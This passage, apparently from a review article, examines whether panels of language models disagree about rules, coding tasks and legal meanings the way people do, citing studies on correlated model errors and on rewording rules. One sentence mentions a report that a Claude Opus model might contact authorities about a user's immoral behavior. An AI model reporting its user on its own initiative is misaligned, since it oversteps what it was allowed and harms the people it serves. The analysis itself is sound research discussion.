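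Two rules drew at least one dissent in more than 85 percent of conversations. One requires responses to clearly recognize a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other requires them to indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit. The conversations came from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with a chatbot, and an answer to an everyday request rarely expresses a desire. Any reader, model or human, has to decide whether silence complies with the rule. Part of the difficulty comes from how He and colleagues prepared the rules. Anthropic's originals were written for choosing which of two responses better supports a value, and that choice can be possible even when neither response says much about the value. He and colleagues rewrote them as absolute requirements that every response "must" meet.

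These results show what the models on the panel disagree about. They cannot show whether people disagree in the same places, by as much, or over the same things, because no people judged the cases in the study. The study has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *At the boundary*, the introduction by Ho, Nyarko and colleagues (2026) to the journal's special feature on law and AI, describes the study's tools for rewriting rules and constraining interpretation, and mentions no human verdicts. Dong and colleagues, who cite the journal version, describe the study's interpreters as model judges.

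### Texts that divide coders also divide models

A direct test requires people and models to apply the same instructions to the same material. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) ran such a test in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, using tasks from political science. Researchers in that field often sort texts with a codebook, a set of written instructions about what counts as an instance of a concept. Deciding whether a speech counts as moral rhetoric under a codebook is much like deciding whether a response breaks a rule.

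The researchers took one yes-or-no concept from each of 14 published studies and drew 100 texts per study at random. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), labeled every text. Three people also labeled every text, using the same codebooks and without discussing difficult cases. The tasks varied widely in difficulty. On average, two coders gave the same label to 98.7 percent of texts for negative campaigning but only 53.3 percent for emotive rhetoric, close to the 50 percent expected from coin flips.

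For each text, the researchers computed the Gini impurity of the 13 model verdicts. They then compared texts on which the three coders were unanimous with texts on which the coders split two to one.

| | Seven tasks with higher coder agreement | Seven tasks with lower coder agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Model Gini impurity, coders unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Model Gini impurity, coders split | 0.250 | 0.239 |
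| Share of texts that split the coders | 19% | 37% |
| Average disagreement among coders | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Average disagreement among models | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The models were roughly three times as divided on the texts that split the coders as on the texts that the coders found clear. An 11–2 vote among the models would produce a value of about 0.25. A 12–1 vote would produce 0.14, so all 13 models must have agreed on many of the clear texts. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the two differences run from 0.120 to 0.229 and from 0.091 to 0.217. Most individual models were also more likely to change their verdict after a small change in the prompt if the text had split the coders.

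This is good evidence that model panels tend to disagree on the same texts people do. The real match is probably closer than the measured one, because three coders are only a rough guide to which texts are contested. If 70 percent of a population would label a text one way, three people drawn from it will still be unanimous 37 percent of the time. Some contested texts therefore ended up among the unanimous ones, while a slip by one coder could put a clear text among the split ones. Both errors make the difference look smaller.

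The last two rows of the table use the published figures to give a rough comparison of how divided the coders and the models were. For people, the corrected Gini impurity is the rate at which two coders give different labels. With three coders and two labels, two of the three pairs disagree on each split text, so the share of split texts is 1.5 times that rate. The models' average is their scores weighted by those shares and multiplied by 13/12, the correction for a panel of thirteen. The models were nearly as divided as the coders on the tasks with higher agreement, but clearly less divided on the other tasks, at 0.15 against 0.25.

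Both averages count some mistakes as disagreement. Each coder labeled 1,400 texts, and tired people make mistakes. The panel includes some old and weak models, which make errors too. Still, the panel's amount of disagreement seems to match people's only where people find the task fairly clear.

### What agreement with people does and doesn't show

The study's title refers to a different comparison, between model–human and human–human agreement. Nakamura and colleagues measured both with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when coders agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. On the tasks with higher agreement, the human coders averaged 0.61 among themselves, and every model except Mistral 7B scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other tasks, the human coders averaged 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

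On the less reliable tasks, models agreed with the coders slightly more than the coders agreed with one another. A panel that leaves out minority opinion altogether could produce the same result. Suppose 60 percent of people would say yes to a text and 40 percent would say no. Two people drawn at random agree 52 percent of the time, while a model that always says yes agrees with a random person 60 percent of the time. A panel of models that always take the majority's side would therefore do well on this measure while showing no disagreement at all.

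A second test has a similar weakness. The researchers set one coder aside and compared each model's labels with that coder's. When the other two coders agreed, models matched the coder set aside on about 89 percent of texts in the more reliable tasks and 81 percent in the less reliable ones. When the other two disagreed, the rates fell to 66 and 65 percent. Models that never disagreed with each other could produce much the same fall, since no single label can match both sides of a split. The Gini figures are better evidence about panels because they measure whether the models differ from each other.

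The second test gives a hint about content. When two coders disagree, the third necessarily sides with one of them, so 66 percent is also the rate at which models joined the two-person majority. That is close to the two-to-one split among the coders. But if the panels had split two to one on every such text, their average Gini impurity would have been about 0.45, and it was 0.25. The panels must often have leaned heavily one way, sometimes toward the pair and sometimes toward the lone coder. The average match across many texts therefore doesn't show that the proportions match on any particular text.

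### Who the coders were

The three coders wrote the paper, and all are PhD students at Harvard with training in political science. They knew what they hoped to find, and they had prepared the codebooks from descriptions in the original articles with help from GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models. Models may find it easier to follow instructions that a model helped write. It is harder to see how any of this would make the coders disagree on the same texts as the models, but three students from one university are a very narrow sample of readers.

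Nakamura and colleagues compared their labels with those of the original human annotators for three of the 14 studies, and obtained labels from subject specialists for two others. They found no systematic sign that they disagreed with these annotators and specialists more than with one another. The main findings also held on three papers that came with their own, more detailed codebooks.

They also recruited 165 Americans online, about 11 per codebook. Each person labeled 20 texts, the ten on which the models had agreed most and the ten on which they had agreed least. The crowd's Gini impurity was 14 percentage points higher on the texts where the models disagreed, so people who had no part in designing the study also disagreed more where the models did. It was 10 points higher on texts where the three coders had disagreed than on texts where they had agreed.

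Model disagreement appears to predict the crowd's disagreement a little better than the coders' disagreement does. The comparison favors the models, though, because the researchers chose texts from the two extremes of model agreement. That choice also makes the 14-point difference larger than it would be for texts drawn at random. Careless answers narrow the difference, because they add disagreement mainly to clear texts. The crowd agreed with the three coders considerably less than the models did, which suggests either that many crowd workers paid little attention or that political science students read codebooks differently from other people.

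### Ranking whole policies

A drafter with several versions of a rule may care less about individual cases than about which version will cause the most argument. Dong and colleagues tested whether simulated readers can rank policies by how much argument they cause, using the campus speech policies and controversies from their human poll. Models told to adopt a stakeholder's identity and answer immediately had given too narrow a range of verdicts, so the researchers first had a model expand each identity into a short paragraph about that person's values and concerns.

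The policy rankings from simulated disagreement and from the human poll had a Spearman correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The human readers were evenly divided among Republicans, independents and Democrats, but the researchers had not specified a party for any simulated reader.

Simpler measures did much worse. The average concreteness of a policy's words, taken from a dictionary of human ratings, had almost no relation to human disagreement. The relation was also weak when a model rated each policy's ambiguity from 1 to 7, and when it was prompted to imagine plausible scenarios and estimate how far people with diverse viewpoints would disagree about them. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from making simulated readers decide actual cases.

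That makes sense if sounding vague and causing disputes are different properties. One policy sounds specific because it prohibits expression that disparages a group on the basis of race, sex, religion or several other listed traits. In one case, a professor tweeted that "white male entitlement" contributed to mass shootings. A reader can't tell from the list of traits whether such a claim about the causes of violence disparages a group, and would notice the problem only when trying to apply the policy.

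A correlation of 0.48 is moderate, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge, and it comes from one domain in one country. Their confidence interval accounts for chance in the selection of human readers but not of policies. If the 20 policies are treated as a sample of all the policies one might write, a standard approximation gives a range of about 0.05 to 0.76 for the correlation. The policies also ran from platitudes to language modeled on the legal test for incitement, and such different texts are probably easier to rank than several similar drafts. However, sampling noise in the human poll would make the correlation lower than it would be with more readers. The result supports a match in which policies draw more disagreement, but not in how much they draw. It leaves open whether simulated and human readers were divided over the same cases within each policy.

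The simulated rankings were quite stable. A ranking based on ten of the 20 cases and ten of the 30 simulated readers correlated at 0.87 with the full ranking. A small panel can therefore reproduce the result of a larger panel of the same kind, which helps keep costs down, but this doesn't show whether either panel resembles people.

### A test with built-in disagreement

Dong and colleagues also built a set of policies to separate vague wording from actual disagreement. Suppose two groups of residents judge which events a public park should allow. Both groups may apply the rule "Events must suit the spirit of the park" identically, accepting picnics and rejecting motor races, even though it sounds vague. But they will clash over whether a rainbow flag breaks the more definite-sounding rule "Events must not display political symbols."

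The real test used the 1999 Australian referendum on becoming a republic, with ten policies of each type, 32 cases and 30 simulated readers. The panel ranked the ten policies designed for consensus as the ten least ambiguous. Both kinds of direct model rating nearly reversed that order.

The test shows that confident wording can pass for clarity in direct ratings. It is weaker evidence about human disputes, because the researchers wrote the simulated readers as two groups that would read the key terms differently. The panel recovered that disagreement, but the test doesn't show whether Australian voters would have divided along the same line. The researchers say that they designed the setup to expose the weaknesses of direct ratings, and that someone could plausibly design another to defeat their method.

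Evidence from real disputes is rarer. Dong and colleagues cite work by Andy Hall and Elliot Paschal (2026), in which a model scored the clarity of prediction-market contracts, agreements that pay out if a stated event occurs. Given one contract that later ended in a dispute and one that didn't, the scores would identify the disputed one about 75 percent of the time. These were direct ratings, not a panel's, so it is a little surprising that they worked when direct ratings of speech policies did not. Hall and Paschal used a rubric built by hand for this type of contract, which may explain the difference.

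### Similar patterns in law and in judgments of quality

Two other studies from 2026 found that models and people find similar things difficult. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three annotators with legal training read 220 U.S. Supreme Court opinions and answer 14 questions about the philosophy behind each, such as whether it leaned toward natural law, which ties law to morality, or legal positivism, which ties it to what institutions have enacted. Two annotators gave the same answer 69 percent of the time. The five questions on which people agreed most, at 76 to 81 percent, were also the five on which models agreed most with people.

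If the two orderings were unrelated, the same five questions would top both only once in 2,002 times. But the models' agreement with people tends to fall wherever people disagree with one another, whether or not the models are divided. The result is therefore only indirect evidence that models and people disagree in the same places, and it concerns types of question rather than individual cases.

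In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked at why readers disagree, which bears more on what their disputes are about. They asked 21 models to choose the better of two chatbot responses and, separately, to say which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or level of detail. On pairs where at least a third of the models dissented from the majority, two models agreed on the better response 49.8 percent of the time and on the attributes 84.3 percent of the time. In one case, 19 models split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans, although all 19 found the same plan more specific. The models largely agreed on the qualities of the responses but weighted them differently.

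Seven people showed the same pattern on 21 cases, with 57.6 percent agreement on which response was better and 92.8 percent on the attributes. Disputes over a behavioral rule may often follow this pattern. Two readers can agree that an answer names a specific drug and omits a warning, but disagree about which fact matters more under a rule against medical advice.

The resemblance is in the structure of the disagreement, but people and models could still give the same qualities very different importance. The study also doesn't establish that they disagree about the same cases, because Cao and colleagues chose the 21 cases shown to people because models disagreed on them, and added only two control cases. Agreement was much lower on some important attributes. When two models preferred different responses, they agreed only 64 percent of the time on which was more factually accurate, so they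 disagreed partly about what the responses got right.

### Rewriting a rule until the panel agrees

If a panel can find the ambiguity in a rule, a developer might use it to remove that ambiguity. He and colleagues tried this on the five rules that caused the most disagreement when a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, applied them under twelve interpretive instructions. In one version, a smaller model proposes ten rewordings per round, and the procedure keeps the one with the lowest entropy across a set of contested conversations. In the other, reinforcement learning trains the smaller model to write rewordings that lower entropy, with a penalty for straying too far from the original text. The researchers then measured entropy on 5,000 new conversations.

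| Original: the response must ... | Revised: the response must ... | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty ... | not promote or condone torture, slavery, cruelty ... | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, independence, reputation ... | not infringe upon anyone's privacy, independence, reputation ... | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect the right to freedom of thought ... | not contain any content that violates the right ... | 0.317 | 0.051 |
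| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

For the rule about overall threats to humanity, an 11–1 split among the twelve instructions would give the original entropy of 0.413. The new figure of 0.033 would result if about 8 percent of conversations had such a split and the instructions led to the same verdict in all the others.

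These are large improvements in the panel's consistency, but people may disagree about the new wording as much as they did about the old. The final test used new conversations, but the model that scored the rewordings had also helped to select them. This model might apply a phrase such as "prioritize actions" the same way under every instruction, while people still argue about whether an answer on holiday plans prioritizes any actions. Ho and colleagues list the general problem among the field's open questions, asking how refinement can aim at more than "merely consistency".

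Seven people reviewed the rewordings, but only to judge whether the meaning had changed substantially. For each of the five rewordings in the table, most of them thought it had not. Their answers make it less likely that the procedure replaced the rules with different ones. They don't show that the new wording is clearer, because a rule can keep its meaning and remain just as open to dispute.

The first three rewordings also suggest that a rule can gain consistency by requiring less. Each revision replaces an instruction to do something with only a prohibition. An answer about cooking neither opposes torture nor condones it, so readers could disagree about whether it satisfies the original rule but can hardly disagree about the revision. People, like the models, would probably agree more about the revised rules, but those rules are weaker. He and colleagues use the torture rule to illustrate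 how a revision can shift meaning, although their discussion reverses the order of the two wordings.

The last rule in the table, the revised one about long-term risks, reached an entropy of only 0.016, yet it doesn't specify whether reporting a user is among the actions to prioritize. If anything, the word "actions" makes that reading more likely. In *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, Nadeem, He and colleagues mention Anthropic's report that a Claude Opus model might contact the authorities about a user's "egregiously immoral" behavior, and they suggest that a principle about being less risky for humanity in the long run could explain this. Ordinary chatbot conversations seldom raise the question of reporting a user, so a panel that judges only such conversations can be almost unanimous while the most consequential ambiguity remains.

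A panel's verdicts on an isolated rule may also not carry over to the document that the rule comes from. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues had models judge the same response under a single rule and under a longer set that contained it. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that a response recommending melatonin for a 10-year-old broke a rule against regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when it was given all 57 rules in the set. When a model's verdicts conflicted in this way, it was almost always more lenient with the longer set, and such conflicts became more common as the set grew. Clearer rulesets made the models more consistent, which gives some support to the general aim of rewriting.

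Defenders of rewriting can also cite a case where clearer instructions helped people. Nakamura and colleagues revised the codebook for one of their less reliable tasks, which asks whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics. They added sharper definitions, explicit rules about what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, and most recent models also agreed more with the coders. One would expect this result if unclear instructions had been dividing both groups.

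It answers only part of the objection, though. People who understood the concept revised the codebook, whereas the procedure that produced the table searched for whatever wording minimized a model's entropy. The coders had also written the revision and were labeling the same texts a second time, so familiarity with both may explain some of the increase. Two of the weaker models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, agreed with the coders less under the longer instructions. A developer who relied on models like these could have rejected a revision that helped people.

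The objection is therefore strong against a procedure that accepts a new wording because the panel agrees on it. It is much weaker when the panel only finds the contested cases and people decide what the rule should say about them. Nakamura and colleagues recommend this second use. They also add a way to calculate bounds on a study's results when some texts remain ambiguous after researchers have made the instructions as clear as they can.

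## The case that models share readings people do not share

A panel of models may agree on a reworded rule because the rule has become clear or because the models all read in the same way. Developers train language models on overlapping text and then adjust them with similar methods. If this gives the models a common slant, adding a model from another company mostly adds a vote for the reading the others already give. The five judges that He and colleagues used, for example, all leaned toward broad readings.

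Suppose a rule forbids demeaning anyone, and a user asks for a birthday-card joke about a friend's weight. Half of the people asked might see the joke as affectionate and half as demeaning, while every model on a panel, after similar training in caution, calls it demeaning. The entropy of the human answers would be 1 bit and the panel's would be 0, the same as for a case that nobody disputes.

### What correlation does to panel size

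Averaging many verdicts works because individual errors tend to cancel out, and shared errors don't. A formula from survey statistics, named after Leslie Kish, gives the cost. If the errors of n readers correlate at r on average, combining their verdicts reduces random error only as much as combining

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent readers would. Five models whose errors correlate at 0.7 are worth 5/3.8, or about 1.3 independent models. A hundred such models would be worth 1.4, and no number of them could be worth more than 1/r, which is 1.43.

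Correlated errors also reduce disagreement among models. When there are two possible verdicts, two models disagree exactly when one errs and the other doesn't. If each errs on a fraction e of cases and their errors have correlation r, they disagree on a fraction 2e(1 − e)(1 − r) of cases. At a correlation of 0.7, a panel shows 30 percent as much disagreement as independent models with the same error rate would.

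Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on the ChaosNLI inference items that 100 people had labeled. The paper counts any label that differs from the human majority's as an error, so an "error" can be a defensible minority reading. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 in the main dataset and 0.35 and 0.33 in the other two. By Kish's formula, which adjusts for this correlation, the nine models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes.

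People's errors also correlate, because anyone is more likely to depart from the majority on a contested item. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing from the human labels, and these panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16, well below the models'.

Some of the correlation among models also comes from shared item difficulty. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) warns that pooling unlike items can make judgments look more dependent than they are. Kohli checked for this by shuffling each model's errors within broad bands of items with similar levels of human disagreement, which left a correlation of 0.06. Items within a band still differed in difficulty, but shared difficulty is unlikely to explain most of the 0.39 correlation.

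### When models make the same mistake

When models err on the same case, they hide a dispute only if they give the same wrong label. If their wrong labels differ, the panel splits and a researcher will notice.

In Kohli's main dataset of 1,000 items, all nine models disagreed with the human majority on 51 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On 29 of the 51, all the models chose the same label. The models also shared a bias toward "contradiction", which made up about half of the wrong labels on the 51 items, although the human majority chose it for only 16.5 percent of the dataset. These counts exclude a more common way for the models to miss a dispute, which is to all side with the majority when a large minority of people disagrees.

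Changing the prompts or using models from more companies did little to reduce the correlation. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the labels and raised the randomness of the answers, but the panel was still worth about 2.2 votes. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.46. The three most similar pairs were all of models from different companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Variety helped more in *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels products for online shops, where errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Its 21 judges were still worth only about 2.6 votes.

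Models also make similar errors on other kinds of task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites for human forecasters. By Kish's formula, the three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people would be equivalent to 1.9 to 2.5. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84 percent, fewer than the best single model.

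*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models also give strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests. Models' ratings of such responses matched human ratings less well where the human annotators disagreed with each other. Some drop is unavoidable, because no single rating can match everyone in a divided group.

### Thirty-two models or four people

Correlated errors are only indirect evidence about disagreement, because calculating them treats the majority's label as correct. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) instead compares a panel of 32 models with the full range of human opinion. For each ChaosNLI item, it measures the distance between the share of models choosing each label and the share of the 100 human annotators choosing it, then calculates how many randomly chosen people would come equally close on average.

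The answers for the three datasets were 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people. The answer was 1.5 for a separate set of online comments that people had rated as toxic or not, which used a partly different panel. On all four, asking four random people would give a better estimate of how opinion divides than asking 32 models. Li and colleagues also projected that the figures for the inference panels would level off between 2.4 and 4.0 if they kept adding similar models.

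Each model had to choose a single label and answered with randomness turned off, so it contributed only the reading it was most likely to give. Most researchers build panels of different models the same way.

### Models that agree on a different standard

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested the shared-slant argument most directly. Three people and five models (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) scored each of 1,182 answers, written in eight Indian languages, to questions about health, finance and everyday life. They scored task quality, which is whether the answer meets constraints that a reader can check. They also scored whether the language is acceptable and whether the answer contains hallucinations, meaning invented content, two standards that Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective.

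Comparing a model with the average of three people would overstate the model's agreement with people, because an average contains less noise than one person's scores. On task quality, that comparison raises the model's correlation from 0.418 to 0.519, above the correlation between two people. The researchers therefore set one person aside and compared both that person and each model with the average of the other two. The last two columns of the table give the results of this matched comparison, converted from the angles the researchers report.

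| Standard | Two people | Two models | One model, one person | Held-out person with the other two | Model with the same two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

On linguistic acceptability, models agree with one another about as much as people do, with a correlation of about 0.36 in each group. If both groups were tracking the same quality and each reader added only independent noise, a model and a person should correlate about that much too. They correlate at 0.207, so what the models have in common only partly overlaps with what the people have in common. The overlap is much greater on task quality, where a model agrees with a person 88 percent as well as another person does.

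A researcher who looked only at the models would find nothing wrong, because a human panel would also produce a correlation of 0.356. The models differ from people in the content of their readings, which no measure of the spread among the models can reveal.

Averaging several models helps up to a point. On task quality, the average of two models matched the other two people slightly better than the held-out person did. On the subjective standards, even the average of five models fell short of the held-out person, at 0.38 against 0.43 for acceptability and 0.41 against 0.44 for hallucinations. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar models would reach only 0.40 and 0.43, still below the held-out person.

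That estimate is fragile because it assumes that each added model brings about 0.6 times the improvement of the one before, and gains from averaging normally shrink more slowly. Applying the standard averaging formula to the table's pairwise correlations gives a panel of unlimited size about 0.42 on acceptability, almost level with the held-out person, and 0.49 on hallucinations, better than the held-out person.

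The comparison also favors the models, because it sets a panel of five against one person. By the same formula, the average of five people would correlate with the other two at about 0.62 on acceptability and 0.63 on hallucinations, while five models reached 0.38 and 0.41. On subjective standards, five models are therefore a much poorer substitute for five people than the comparison with one person suggests. This holds even if the claim about unlimited panels is wrong.

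None of these items is a behavioral rule. Deciding whether a Tamil sentence sounds natural is different from deciding whether an answer breaks a rule against giving medical advice, and models may simply know some Indian languages poorly. Models agreed with each other more than with people by amounts ranging from 0.227 in Bengali to almost nothing in Telugu, though each language had only 60 to 300 answers. The contrast between checkable and subjective standards also depends on a single checkable standard. These correlations show whether models and people rank answers alike, not whether the answers that divide people also divide models.

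### Models on the letter and the purpose of a rule

Nunes and colleagues provide the closest evidence on actual rules. They used stories about shoes, dogs, vehicles and hunting in which a rule's wording conflicts with its purpose. They released the study in March 2025, and a revision from August 2026 covers 13 models. In the first experiment, they gave the stories to GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B, and ran each model 240 times.

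Both the letter and the purpose of a rule affected every model's ratings, as they had people's. Like people, the models also gave the letter less weight in the newly written stories. The researchers had not expected that difference, and they wrote the new stories after the models' training data ended, so the models can't have been repeating published results. A second experiment with four newer models compared average ratings across 32 combinations of story and violation. The median correlation with people's averages was 0.91, and the lowest was 0.78.

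The models' ratings varied less than people's. On the seven-point scale, people's ratings of the same case had an average standard deviation of 1.16, while the four models in the first experiment had 0.57 to 0.70. The models thus showed between a quarter and just over a third of the human variance. The difference was statistically significant for GPT-4o and Claude, but not for the other two. Nunes and colleagues had already chosen the randomness setting at which each model's variation came closest to people's, yet some models still gave the same rating every time on some stories.

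These figures compare repeated runs of one model with a group of different people, and a panel of several models would probably have varied more. In another experiment, the prompt told the models to reflect for 15 seconds before answering. Claude 3 Opus found a violation in 98 percent of the cases that broke only the letter of the rule and 24 percent of those that broke only its purpose. The figures for Gemini Pro 1.5 were 70 and 49 percent. A panel of these two models would include roughly one strict reading and one mixed one. Nunes and colleagues don't report how a pooled panel compares with people.

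A high correlation with human averages is also weaker evidence than it looks. Among people who had to wait before answering, the share who said the rule was broken rose by about 66 percentage points when its letter was violated and by about 24 when its purpose was violated. If people's average verdicts followed those two effects exactly, a panel made up entirely of strict readers of the letter, who ignore purpose, would correlate with them at 0.94 while leaving out a reading that influences people.

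### A human reader of public comments

A panel of models cannot represent a reading that people reach but none of its members produces. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) examined this using 1,260 public comments on a proposed U.S. Department of Agriculture rule about what shops must stock to accept SNAP, the federal food-assistance benefit. Four models recorded whether each comment supported the rule and what its main argument was.

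All four models identified whether a comment expressed support or opposition with at least 92 percent accuracy in a sample that the researchers checked by hand. But when they could put the argument in their own words, all four described the same kind of argument for only 1.4 percent of the comments, and they described three or four different kinds for 78 percent. Models can evidently differ far more than the shared-slant argument predicts when they aren't given a list of answers.

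The researchers then gave them a list of 17 categories that experts had drawn up. Full agreement rose to 30 percent, and the share of comments assigned three or four different categories fell to 12 percent. Najera and colleagues argue that the list suppressed the differences without resolving them. A fixed set of verdicts, such as "complies" and "breaks", may also suppress differences between readings of a rule.

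For 40 of the comments, a human annotator and the four models first wrote labels independently, then saw other labels and could revise their own. The annotator revised 21 labels, and 9 of those revisions introduced a framing absent from the first round. In one comment, a trainee dietitian in rural Wisconsin described families with few shops and little transport. The models' labels were about access to food and nutrition. The annotator chose food insecurity in both rounds, explaining that it covers slightly more than access.

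This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that people in general see what models miss. There was only one annotator, and some models introduced new framings too. Llama introduced 12 and Mistral 6, though GPT-5.4 and Gemini introduced none. Models were prompted for an argument of one or two words, while the annotator wrote whole clauses, so the software that grouped similar labels may have treated some differences in phrasing as differences in meaning.

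### Astronomers' questions and blurry photographs

Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, found that two models agreed with each other much more than two human raters did. Raters read a research question in astronomy and abstracts of later papers, then decided whether the papers had answered the question, partly addressed it, only posed it again or ignored it. On 90 questions, the two human raters had a Cohen's kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two frontier models from different companies, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had a kappa of 0.60.

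Each of those two models agreed with the professional annotators at 0.21. Mao points out that anyone who had used agreement between models to certify the labels would have overestimated their reliability about threefold. Mao blames the labels, because the instructions never settled how much evidence counts as an answer. If so, the models filled that gap in a similar way and the people did not, which is how an ambiguous rule could look clear when judged by a panel of models. But the human figure comes from a single pair, a professional team and Mao, who is not an astronomer, and two specialists might have agreed much more.

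Image recognition offers an analogy. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) compared eight image classifiers with people on CIFAR-10H, a collection of small, blurry photographs of animals and vehicles, and FER+, a collection of faces with different expressions. On 50.4 percent of all the photographs and 33.5 percent of all the faces, the classifiers were unanimous but people were divided.

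The first of those percentages is less alarming than it seems, because about 51 people labeled each photograph and a single odd answer counted as division. If every reader, human or machine, had a 2 percent chance of giving an odd answer on any photograph, at least one of 51 people would do so 64 percent of the time, and at least one of eight classifiers would do so 15 percent of the time. The actual figures were 64 and 16.5 percent. The faces are a fairer test because at most ten people labeled each one. The eight classifiers were still unanimous on 46 percent of the faces that divided people.

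The classifiers learned from examples with one label each, so their training data did not show which images are ambiguous. Language models learn from text in which people argue with each other, so they should have a better chance of learning both sides of a dispute.

### Why the favorable and unfavorable results can both hold

Part of the conflict comes from the choice of statistic. Nakamura and colleagues found that models were about three times as divided on texts that split human coders as on other texts, whether they measured division by Gini impurity or entropy. Kohli found that the entropy of nine models' labels had a rank correlation of only 0.30 with the entropy of people's labels. The same data can produce both a threefold difference, which looks like success, and a low rank correlation, which looks like failure. Singh and Pakrashi's classifiers gave conflicting labels to 22 percent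 of the photographs that divided people and to 7 percent of the rest, but the rank correlation was 0.32.

People disagreed about 85 percent of the photographs that divided the classifiers, compared with 64 percent of all photographs, so disagreement among the classifiers was a fairly good sign of human disagreement. But the classifiers agreed on 78 percent of the photographs that divided people, so their agreement was a poor sign that people agreed. If language models behave similarly on rules, a developer can learn something from the cases that divide a panel of models, but much less from the cases on which the panel agrees.

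Li and colleagues showed that the choice of statistic alone can greatly change the conclusion. Their 32 models were worth about two votes by the usual calculation from correlated errors, and 2.3 to 3.8 people by closeness to the human shares. A third measure gave 4.2 to 6.5, but it counts the different directions in which the models depart from human opinion, so a panel can score high on it and still be far from what people think.

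The choice of cases also matters, because telling a clear case from a contested one is easier than ranking contested cases by how contested they are. Nakamura and colleagues drew texts at random, and their three coders were unanimous on most of them. Kohli's items came from a collection built largely around disagreement. In the main dataset, at least 80 percent of annotators agreed on only 18 percent of the items.

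Models and people look most alike on standards that a reader can check, which give both groups a common target. Mukherjee and colleagues found this when they compared task quality with the subjective standards. The political science results fit this too, since models were nearly as divided as the coders on the more reliable tasks but not on the less reliable ones. A panel of models should therefore stand in for people better on a rule against naming a prescription drug than on a rule against being condescending.

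Results also depend on which people the models are compared with. In the political science study, the models agreed with the trained coders more than an online crowd did. In the astronomy study, the two frontier models' agreement was 0.21 with the professional team and 0.02 with the non-expert. A panel of models may reproduce disputes among readers with particular training and miss those among the wider public.

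The last difference is the mix of models. Nakamura and colleagues' panel included some weak models, whose mistakes add to the spread. Weak models probably make more mistakes on difficult texts, which are often the texts people dispute, so their mistakes can make a panel look more human. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two with models ranked 15th or lower for accuracy. The panel's label shares moved closer to people's in all eight tests. A developer who updates a panel to the newest and strongest models may therefore find that it disagrees less about a rule, even though neither the rule nor people's opinions of it have changed.

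## The legal dispute over replacing surveys of ordinary readers with models

When an American court must decide what a disputed word means to ordinary people, a survey would answer the question directly. Chief Justice John Roberts said during a Supreme Court argument that polling 100 ordinary English speakers would probably be the most useful method. Courts rarely have such a poll, and some judges and scholars now propose questioning language models instead. Both supporters and critics have tested this idea against surveys of people, mainly Tobia's survey about vehicles and the insurance survey by Waldon and colleagues.

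### Thirty answers from three models

Judge Kevin Newsom of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit brought the idea into the courts in 2024 with two concurring opinions, which add a judge's own views to the court's decision. The first was in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a dispute over whether insurance for "landscaping" covered a contractor who had installed an in-ground trampoline. Newsom asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". His main reason, quoted in *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), was that models train on an enormous range of writing, from novels and dissertations to "gossip rags and comment threads", so they should be able to predict how ordinary people use words.

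The question in *United States v. Deleon* was whether someone who threatens a person with a gun has "physically restrained" that person. Newsom asked three models for the ordinary meaning of the phrase, ten times each. The thirty answers differed in phrasing and structure but shared a core idea of restraint by physical means. Newsom found the variation reassuring, because ordinary people would also word their answers differently while agreeing on the essentials.

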